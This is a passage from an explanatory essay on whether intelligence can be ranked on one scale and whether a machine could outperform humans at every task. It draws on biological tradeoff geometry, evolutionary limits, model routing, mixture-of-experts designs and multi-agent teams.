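One of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples is image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Tiny changes that people can't see can make a classifier mislabel a picture completely. They cite research by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people don't notice. Critics have taken the errors as proof that such programs understand nothing, but optical illusions fool people too, and nobody concludes from them that people lack general intelligence. On this view, neither one absurd mistake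 nor one excellent test score shows whether a system has general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point about weightings is right for pairs like E and F, but not for pairs like E and G, whose ranking is the same under every positive weighting. How common each kind of pair is depends on how strongly abilities correlate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider these correlations weak between species and, to some extent, within them. The evidence from human tests and AI benchmarks is less favourable to their view, since both show substantial positive correlations. Their case is stronger for comparisons between people and machines, where those correlations may not hold.

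The prediction of strange intelligence fits the models that miscounted an apple and an orange. But a machine that works differently from a brain could have very uneven abilities that are all above the human level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages as long as human and machine architectures differ, but they don't identify any task that only a human architecture could do well.

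### The supersized machines parody

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), published on April 1, 2017, the same month as Kelly's essay, gives seven mock proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One is based on the ambiguity of "human-level largeness", which might refer to height, weight, volume or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". Since there are infinitely many such measures, any future machine will supposedly be larger than humans on some and smaller on others. According to a footnote, lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

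The conclusion is absurd because a container ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than any person, so it is larger even though nobody has agreed on a single measure of size. The parody is therefore an objection to the last step of Kelly's argument, which infers that the comparison is meaningless because there is no single measure.

The comparison between size and intelligence works less well against the prediction that no machine will be better than people at everything. Enlarging an object without changing its shape increases its length, surface area and volume. Geometry guarantees this, but nothing guarantees that mental abilities rise together. Their positive correlations are evidence only about the kinds of minds that researchers have tested.

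Size involves tradeoffs too. With a fixed amount of steel, a taller lamp post has to be thinner, but with more steel it can be both taller and thicker. Intelligence would be like size in this way if all tradeoffs between abilities were budget tradeoffs. The ship example has no equivalent of a limit tradeoff.

People also agree fairly well on which measures count as size. A ship has less surface area per kilogram than a person, but nobody thinks this makes the ship smaller. People agree much less about whether echolocation or comforting a child counts as a mental ability.

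Part of the parody doesn't apply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, because they call a machine that beats people at virtually every intellectual task unlikely, not impossible. Their argument about arbitrary weights is more vulnerable, because any weighting of length, width, height and weight is also arbitrary, yet the ship comes out ahead under every weighting.

### Triangles of specialists in biology

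Biologists can look for tradeoffs without knowing in advance which tasks conflict. In 2012, Uri Alon's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel proposed doing this by searching for a recognisable geometric pattern that tradeoffs between tasks should leave in the traits of living things.

Suppose birds use their beaks to crack seeds and to pick insects. The best beak for seeds is 10 mm long and 10 mm deep, the best for insects is 20 mm long and 10 mm deep, and a beak gets worse at a task the further its measurements are from the best ones. Two other beaks compare as follows:

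| Beak | Distance from the best beak for seeds | Distance from the best beak for insects |
|---|---|---|
| 14 mm long, 13 mm deep | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| 14 mm long, 10 mm deep | 4.0 | 6.0 |

The shallower beak is better at both tasks, so natural selection should eliminate the deeper one. The same reasoning applies to every beak that isn't on the straight line between the best beak for one task and the best beak for the other. On that line, moving closer to one end means moving away from the other. With three tasks, the surviving types fill a triangle with specialists at the corners and generalists in the middle, and with four they fill a tetrahedron. Any type in the triangle that is better than another at one of the tasks is worse at a different one.

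The exact shape depends on how performance declines. Sheftel, Shoval and colleagues (2013) found in *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space* that under looser assumptions the edges usually curve slightly, but the shapes stay simple.

To test for tradeoffs, researchers fit a triangle around the measurements of many species and compare its area with the area inside a rubber band stretched around the same points. The closer the two areas are, the better the triangle fits. They then shuffle each trait among the species at random and check whether the real data fit a triangle better than at least 95% of the shuffled sets. If so, the species nearest the corners suggest which tasks are being traded off. *The Mass-Longevity Triangle* (Szekely, Korem and colleagues, 2015) applied this approach to the body mass and lifespan of 2,105 warm-blooded species and found bats, shrews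 and whales near the three corners.

### Disputes over the triangles

Triangles can also appear without a tradeoff. Edelaar (2013), in *Comment on "Evolutionary trade-offs, Pareto optimality, and the geometry of phenotype space"*, objected that the test treats species as independent data points. Related species resemble one another because they share ancestors, and shuffling destroys these resemblances. Alon's group replied in *Response to comment* (2013) that its predictions held in new tests that avoid this problem.

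Sun and Zhang (2021), in *Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference*, simulated 100 species whose traits drifted at random along a family tree, with no natural selection and so no tradeoffs. The standard test still found a significant triangle or similar shape in 75 of 100 simulations. In 72 of those 75, every corner also had distinctive features that could have been mistaken for evidence of a task. When the simulated species were all equally related, the false shapes disappeared. Sun and Zhang also warn that researchers make many choices when they prepare the data, and could keep changing them until a triangle appears.

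Adler, Tendler and colleagues (2021) replied for Alon's group in *Controls for Phylogeny and Robust Analysis in Pareto Task Inference*. They accepted that the original shuffling can exaggerate significance, and introduced a stricter version that swaps traits only between species with the same immediate ancestor. The triangle for mass and lifespan passed this test (p = 0.024), as did one for the shells of ammonites, extinct relatives of squid (p = 0.012). They also said their group had checked whether its results held up under different ways of preparing the data.

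Only five groups of ammonites survived one mass extinction, and only two survived another. Each time, the survivors' descendants evolved to fill statistically the same triangle of shell shapes. This repetition is better evidence of a tradeoff between tasks than a single triangle would be. But ammonites may have been unable to grow shells of other shapes, in which case the triangle would show the limits of what they could grow rather than a tradeoff.

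The method is still in use, and the 2026 paper *ParTIpy* presents new software for it. The method would be hard to apply to AI models because the theory assumes that every type has reached the best compromise for its environment, whereas many older AI models are worse than newer ones at almost everything. Many models are also modified copies of a few base models, so shared ancestry could create false triangles among them too.

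### Three claims about superhuman minds

Debates about superhuman AI often mix up three claims:

- All minds can be ranked on one scale.
- Some possible minds dominate humans on the tasks that matter.
- Ability has no upper bound.

A mind could dominate humans, meaning outperform them at every task, even if minds can't all be ranked on a single scale and ability has an upper limit. Suppose there are ten tasks, each with a maximum score of 100, and no human scores above 70 on any of them. One machine scores 95 on the first five tasks and 80 on the rest, and another does the reverse. Both machines dominate every human, although neither dominates the other.

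The other two claims also don't imply that any mind dominates humans. Even if all minds could be ranked, humans might be at the top, and a machine could calculate ever more digits of pi without getting better at anything else.

Even people who think intelligence is one universal capacity don't have to believe that all minds can be ranked. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* notes that there could be a best way to turn computing resources into performance while different systems are best under different resource limits.

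Whether ability has an upper bound can depend on the scale. Epoch AI's formula turns a capability that can be any number into a score between 0% and 100%. Models rank in the same order on both scales, so the order alone can't show whether ability has a limit. The essay on measuring AI progress gives the example of chess engines, which no longer lose to people. It is unclear whether this makes them a thousand times better at chess or only much less likely to make mistakes.

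The claim that a mind dominates humans is easier to check, because it only requires comparing the two on each task. Some pluralists about intelligence would object that different minds don't face the same tasks, and that an ant and a person finding their way home are solving different problems. The objection is more plausible for ants than for AI systems, which people ask to write the same proofs and programs as human workers.

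Which tasks matter in a comparison depends on the question being asked. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a newsletter essay that draws on the parody, is about the danger from AI. It concedes that adult humans probably aren't smarter than chimpanzees in every way. But humans can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases. The few things that chimpanzees do better don't protect them, and they survive because humans let them.

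A commenter below the essay agrees that AI could be dangerous but expects even very capable systems to keep some serious weaknesses. These systems could avoid many of the tasks they do badly, much as people turn on the light before entering a dark room. But a system attempting something very large would probably run into some of its weaknesses anyway.

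## Whether more resources or combined specialists remove the tradeoffs

A system with serious weaknesses could use extra resources to fix them, or pass the tasks it does badly to another system. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, the 2017 reply to Kelly and Hoel, describes both remedies. It accepts that minds face tradeoffs but denies that human limits show where those tradeoffs begin to matter.

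### Where human limits come from

The reply argues that most limits on human thought come from biology. Small, densely packed neurons seem to process complex information better, but those in the human cortex couldn't get much smaller without starting to fire at random. A bigger brain would use more energy, produce more heat and need longer connections, which delay signals. A baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal, which can't get much wider in an animal that walks upright.

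Natural selection also rewarded reproduction rather than good reasoning. Someone who lives in a group may do better by being likeable and relying on other people's intelligence than by working things out alone. In the reply, this becomes an argument against Kelly, because if abilities trade off, a designed mind can give up everything that only a living body needs and become better at reasoning.

A computer doesn't face these limits at the same level as a brain. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a 100-megawatt data centre uses five million times as much power, and childbirth doesn't limit its size. But chips have their own limits, and the reply concedes that nobody knows where the tradeoffs for artificial minds lie. Kelly asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum. Facts about brains can't answer that question, but machines already play chess far better than any person.

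### Why evolution hasn't made people smarter already

We still have reason to expect hidden drawbacks when someone tries to improve an evolved mind. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) suggest asking of any proposed enhancement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If a small change in brain chemistry improved memory without any drawbacks, natural selection would probably have produced it already.

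Studies of stimulants fit this suspicion. In 2005, Randall, Shneerson and File found that modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved performance only in people with lower IQs. In 2009, Farah and colleagues found that amphetamine helped low scorers on a word-association test but made high scorers worse. Chance could explain part of this pattern, because people with unusually low or high scores tend to score closer to the average next time. Another explanation is that attention needs a balance between giving up before finishing and sticking too long with an approach that isn't working. A drug that lengthens concentration would then help only people who give up too soon.

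Bostrom and Sandberg think people can sometimes improve on evolution's compromises because conditions have changed. The brain makes up 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, and about 60% in newborns. That much energy was hard to supply when food was scarce, but many people today would gladly eat more in return for more mental energy. Caesarean sections have also partly removed the limit that birth sets on head size. In other cases, people want something that evolution never favoured, such as contraception.

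Evolution also lacks some of the tools that engineers have. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, note that evolution could probably never have produced silicon chips. It can also get stuck when every small change makes things worse, whereas an engineer can change a whole design at once. Losing the appendix might have helped our ancestors, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so evolution may have had no safe way to shrink it gradually. Evolution is also slow. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it, or 230,000 years at 25 years per generation.

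### Which conflicts a larger budget relieves

Del Giudice and Crespi sort tradeoffs by four properties that any system with a purpose can have:

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Performance | Producing the intended result |
| Efficiency | Using little time, energy, memory or machinery |
| Robustness | Performing well despite noise or damage |
| Flexibility | Performing well with many kinds of input, including new ones |

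These form six pairs, three of which include efficiency. More resources directly ease the tradeoffs in those three, because a mind with plenty of resources can waste some and still have enough. For example, it can keep spare copies of parts that might fail.

In the other three pairs, neither property is about saving resources, but extra resources often help. Performance and robustness conflict in statistics because a complicated model that fits its data closely also fits the noise. Averaging many such models cancels much of the noise. If the models' random errors correlate at 0.2, averaging ten models cuts the error variance to 28% of a single model's, and averaging a hundred cuts it to 21%. No number of models gets it below 20%, because the models share some of their errors, and reducing it further would require different data.

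Robustness and flexibility can conflict because new information may look like noise. Del Giudice and Crespi describe two systems that identify aircraft from pictures. One has a fixed list of aircraft and matches every picture to something on it. The other can add new types to its list, but must classify an unfamiliar shape as either a secret aircraft or an ordinary one seen from an odd angle. More computation helps only if the picture contains enough information to distinguish the two.

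### A memory circuit that uses more energy

Yan and Wang (2020), in *Non-equilibrium landscape and flux reveal the stability-flexibility-energy tradeoff in working memory*, simulated a circuit in which extra energy eases the conflict between robustness and flexibility. The circuit has two groups of neurons. Each group excites itself and inhibits the other, so the active group tends to stay active, and its activity stores a memory. The circuit is robust if noise takes a long time to disrupt that memory, and flexible if a new signal can quickly change which group is active.

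When the neurons excite themselves only weakly, strengthening that excitation makes a memory more stable but harder to replace. Beyond a certain strength, the circuit gains an intermediate state, with both groups active, through which it can pass from one memory to the other. If inhibition is strong too, new signals can then switch the circuit much faster, while its resistance to noise falls only modestly. Among equally flexible circuits, those with the intermediate state are more robust.

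The circuits with this better compromise also use more energy. Yan and Wang calculate this energy from the physics of the simulation, not from a model of metabolism. But extra energy doesn't help with every task. When the circuit has to remember the first signal and ignore later ones, the stepping stone uses more energy and makes the memory worse.

### Choosing the right specialist

A designer can also combine several specialists and send each task to the right one. Such a system matches every specialist at its own task, except when it chooses the wrong one. The 2017 reply describes a machine that could do this internally by switching its modules on and off. For example, if a good memory interferes with creativity, the machine might turn its memory off for creative tasks, which a person can't do.

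Suppose each specialist scores 95% on its own kind of task and 40% on others, while a generalist scores 85% on everything. If a program called a router picks the right specialist with probability p, the system's average score is

95p + 40(1 − p)

This exceeds 85 when p is greater than 45/55, or about 82%:

| How often the router is right | System's score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 67.5% |
| 70% | 78.5% |
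| 82% | 85.1% |
| 90% | 89.5% |
| 100% | 95% |

If the specialists scored 70% outside their own fields, the router would need to be right only 60% of the time.

Keeping the generalist also helps. The system should then use a specialist only when the probability that it is the right one is above 82%. If the system can identify the right specialist with certainty for 60% of tasks and gives the rest to the generalist, it scores 91%. The system needs enough memory to hold the generalist and all the specialists, even though only one of them is used for each task.

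### How well routers choose between language models

Some AI products, including OpenAI's GPT-5 from 2025, already use routers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, tested ten routing methods. GPT-5 was the best of 13 leading models. The best router was up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, or up to 32% cheaper at the same accuracy. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, although it chose from a different set of models.

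Li and colleagues also tested 20 small models of similar size, some of them built for code or finance. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores:

| Method of choosing a model | Score |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8% |
| Always the best single model | 68.0% |
| The best router | 71.9% |
| The best model for each test, picked in hindsight | 73.1% |
| A correct model for each question, whenever there is one | 91.6% |

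Using the best model for each test scores only five points higher than using the best single model throughout, so specialising by subject made little difference here. Most of the gap to 91.6% comes from individual questions that some models got right and others didn't. Routers are bad at predicting which models will get these questions right. When at most three of the 20 models had the right answer, a leading router picked one of them only about a quarter of the time.

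Some of those right answers could be lucky guesses that no router could predict. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by judging each of nine models on the majority of its ten attempts at a question. A perfect router's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so luck explains little of the gap. Across five benchmarks and 21 routing methods, even the best routers scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect one. Ten times as much training data, along with larger networks and more thorough training, added only 1.2 points on average. Routers mostly learned which models are good overall. Lu and colleagues suggest showing the router part of each model's answer before it chooses, but this would take extra computation.

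### Experts and tools inside one system

Mixture-of-experts models make the choice inside a single network. Many of their layers contain smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. The layer then combines their outputs. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token.

A mixture-of-experts design lets a model store more without much more computation per token, which can reduce competition between tasks for parameters. But the experts don't have to be specialists in the ordinary sense. When Mistral AI examined its Mixtral model, it found no obvious link between a text's topic and the experts that processed it.

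A model can also use tools, such as a calculator. A model with a calculator is almost as good at arithmetic as the calculator itself, provided it uses the calculator when needed and enters the right numbers. If it uses the calculator for 98% of the sums that need one and enters 99% of those correctly, it gets at least 97% of all such sums right.

### Teams of agents

Agents can divide a task among themselves, but they have to coordinate. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with teams under fixed computing budgets. Teams without a leader did 9.2% better at navigating websites, where agents can search in parallel. Every type of team did 39% to 70% worse at planning, where each step has to fit the earlier ones. Adding agents also tended to worsen results when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

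Messages between agents used up computation that the agents needed for the work. A larger budget could replace that computation, but the steps of a plan would still depend on one another.

Teams can also fail to use the expertise they have. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, found that teams of language models fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member, even when the teams knew who the expert was. They compromised between everyone's views instead of deferring to the expert, and larger teams did worse. But compromising protects a team against members who try to mislead it, and it is unclear whether training can teach teams to defer to experts without losing this protection.

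Coordination gets harder as teams grow. Five agents that all communicate with one another form 10 pairs, and 50 agents form 1,225. If one of the 50 coordinates the other 49, they need only 49 connections. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that organising agents like a surgical team can limit coordination overhead. But a coordinator has to understand everyone's reports, so a team of specialists may still need a generalist.

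### Problems that cross specialties

Routing works best when each task belongs to one specialty. Suppose a task has two parts from different fields, and both must be right. At the earlier success rates, one specialist alone succeeds 38% of the time (0.95 × 0.40) and the generalist 72% (0.85 × 0.85). Two specialists who each do their own part succeed 90% of the time if they communicate perfectly. If misunderstandings ruin more than about 20% of their attempts, the generalist does better.

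Some problems can't be divided this way. A biologist might be stuck on a question with the same mathematical form as one economists have already solved. If neither side knows enough about the other's field, they may never notice the similarity. A commenter on the 2017 reply adds that minds made of many specialised parts would contain more bottlenecks, so they would be harder to improve just by making them larger.

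According to the reply, people already combine their knowledge very inefficiently, because language is slow and vague and each person has to learn many of the same things. Even so, human civilisation comes close to Hoel's superorganism, since people can live almost anywhere on Earth and defeat most other species when they want to. Artificial specialists that exchanged information directly and duplicated less of each other's knowledge could do better.

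Kelly could reply that a civilisation isn't one mind. But brains and computer programs also consist of smaller systems inside larger ones, and Del Giudice and Crespi say that what counts as "the system" depends on the level of analysis. A reasonable test is how freely the parts can use each other's knowledge. The experts in a mixture-of-experts model build on each other's results from layer to layer, so together they can reasonably be considered one mind. A website that forwards each question to one of several separate models has a weaker claim, because the models don't use each other's knowledge. The distinction matters for Kelly's prediction that no one entity will do everything better than people, but it matters much less to someone who has to compete with the whole collection.

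### Limits that no budget removes

Even with an unlimited budget, no mind can search an unlimited memory in a fixed time, because signals can't travel faster than light. Light covers three metres in ten billionths of a second, so a mind that needs to request a fact from memory and receive it within that time must store it no more than 1.5 metres away. Only a limited amount of memory fits within that distance. Computers deal with this limit by keeping a small, fast memory close to the processor and larger, slower ones further away.

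Another commenter on the 2017 reply points out that some problems need a minimum number of steps. Sorting a million items in random order by comparing two at a time takes about 18.5 million comparisons, however intelligent the sorter is. This limits every mind, but it isn't a tradeoff between abilities, because a mind can be good at sorting without being worse at anything else.

Missing information can create a tradeoff that neither more resources nor combined specialists can remove. A mind can't tell which of two unknown options is better without trying them, however much it can compute. If two tasks look identical when they arrive but need opposite answers, a router can't reliably send each one to the right specialist. In the game with the secret language, a system could contain a perfect specialist for each possible language and still lack the information to choose the right one.
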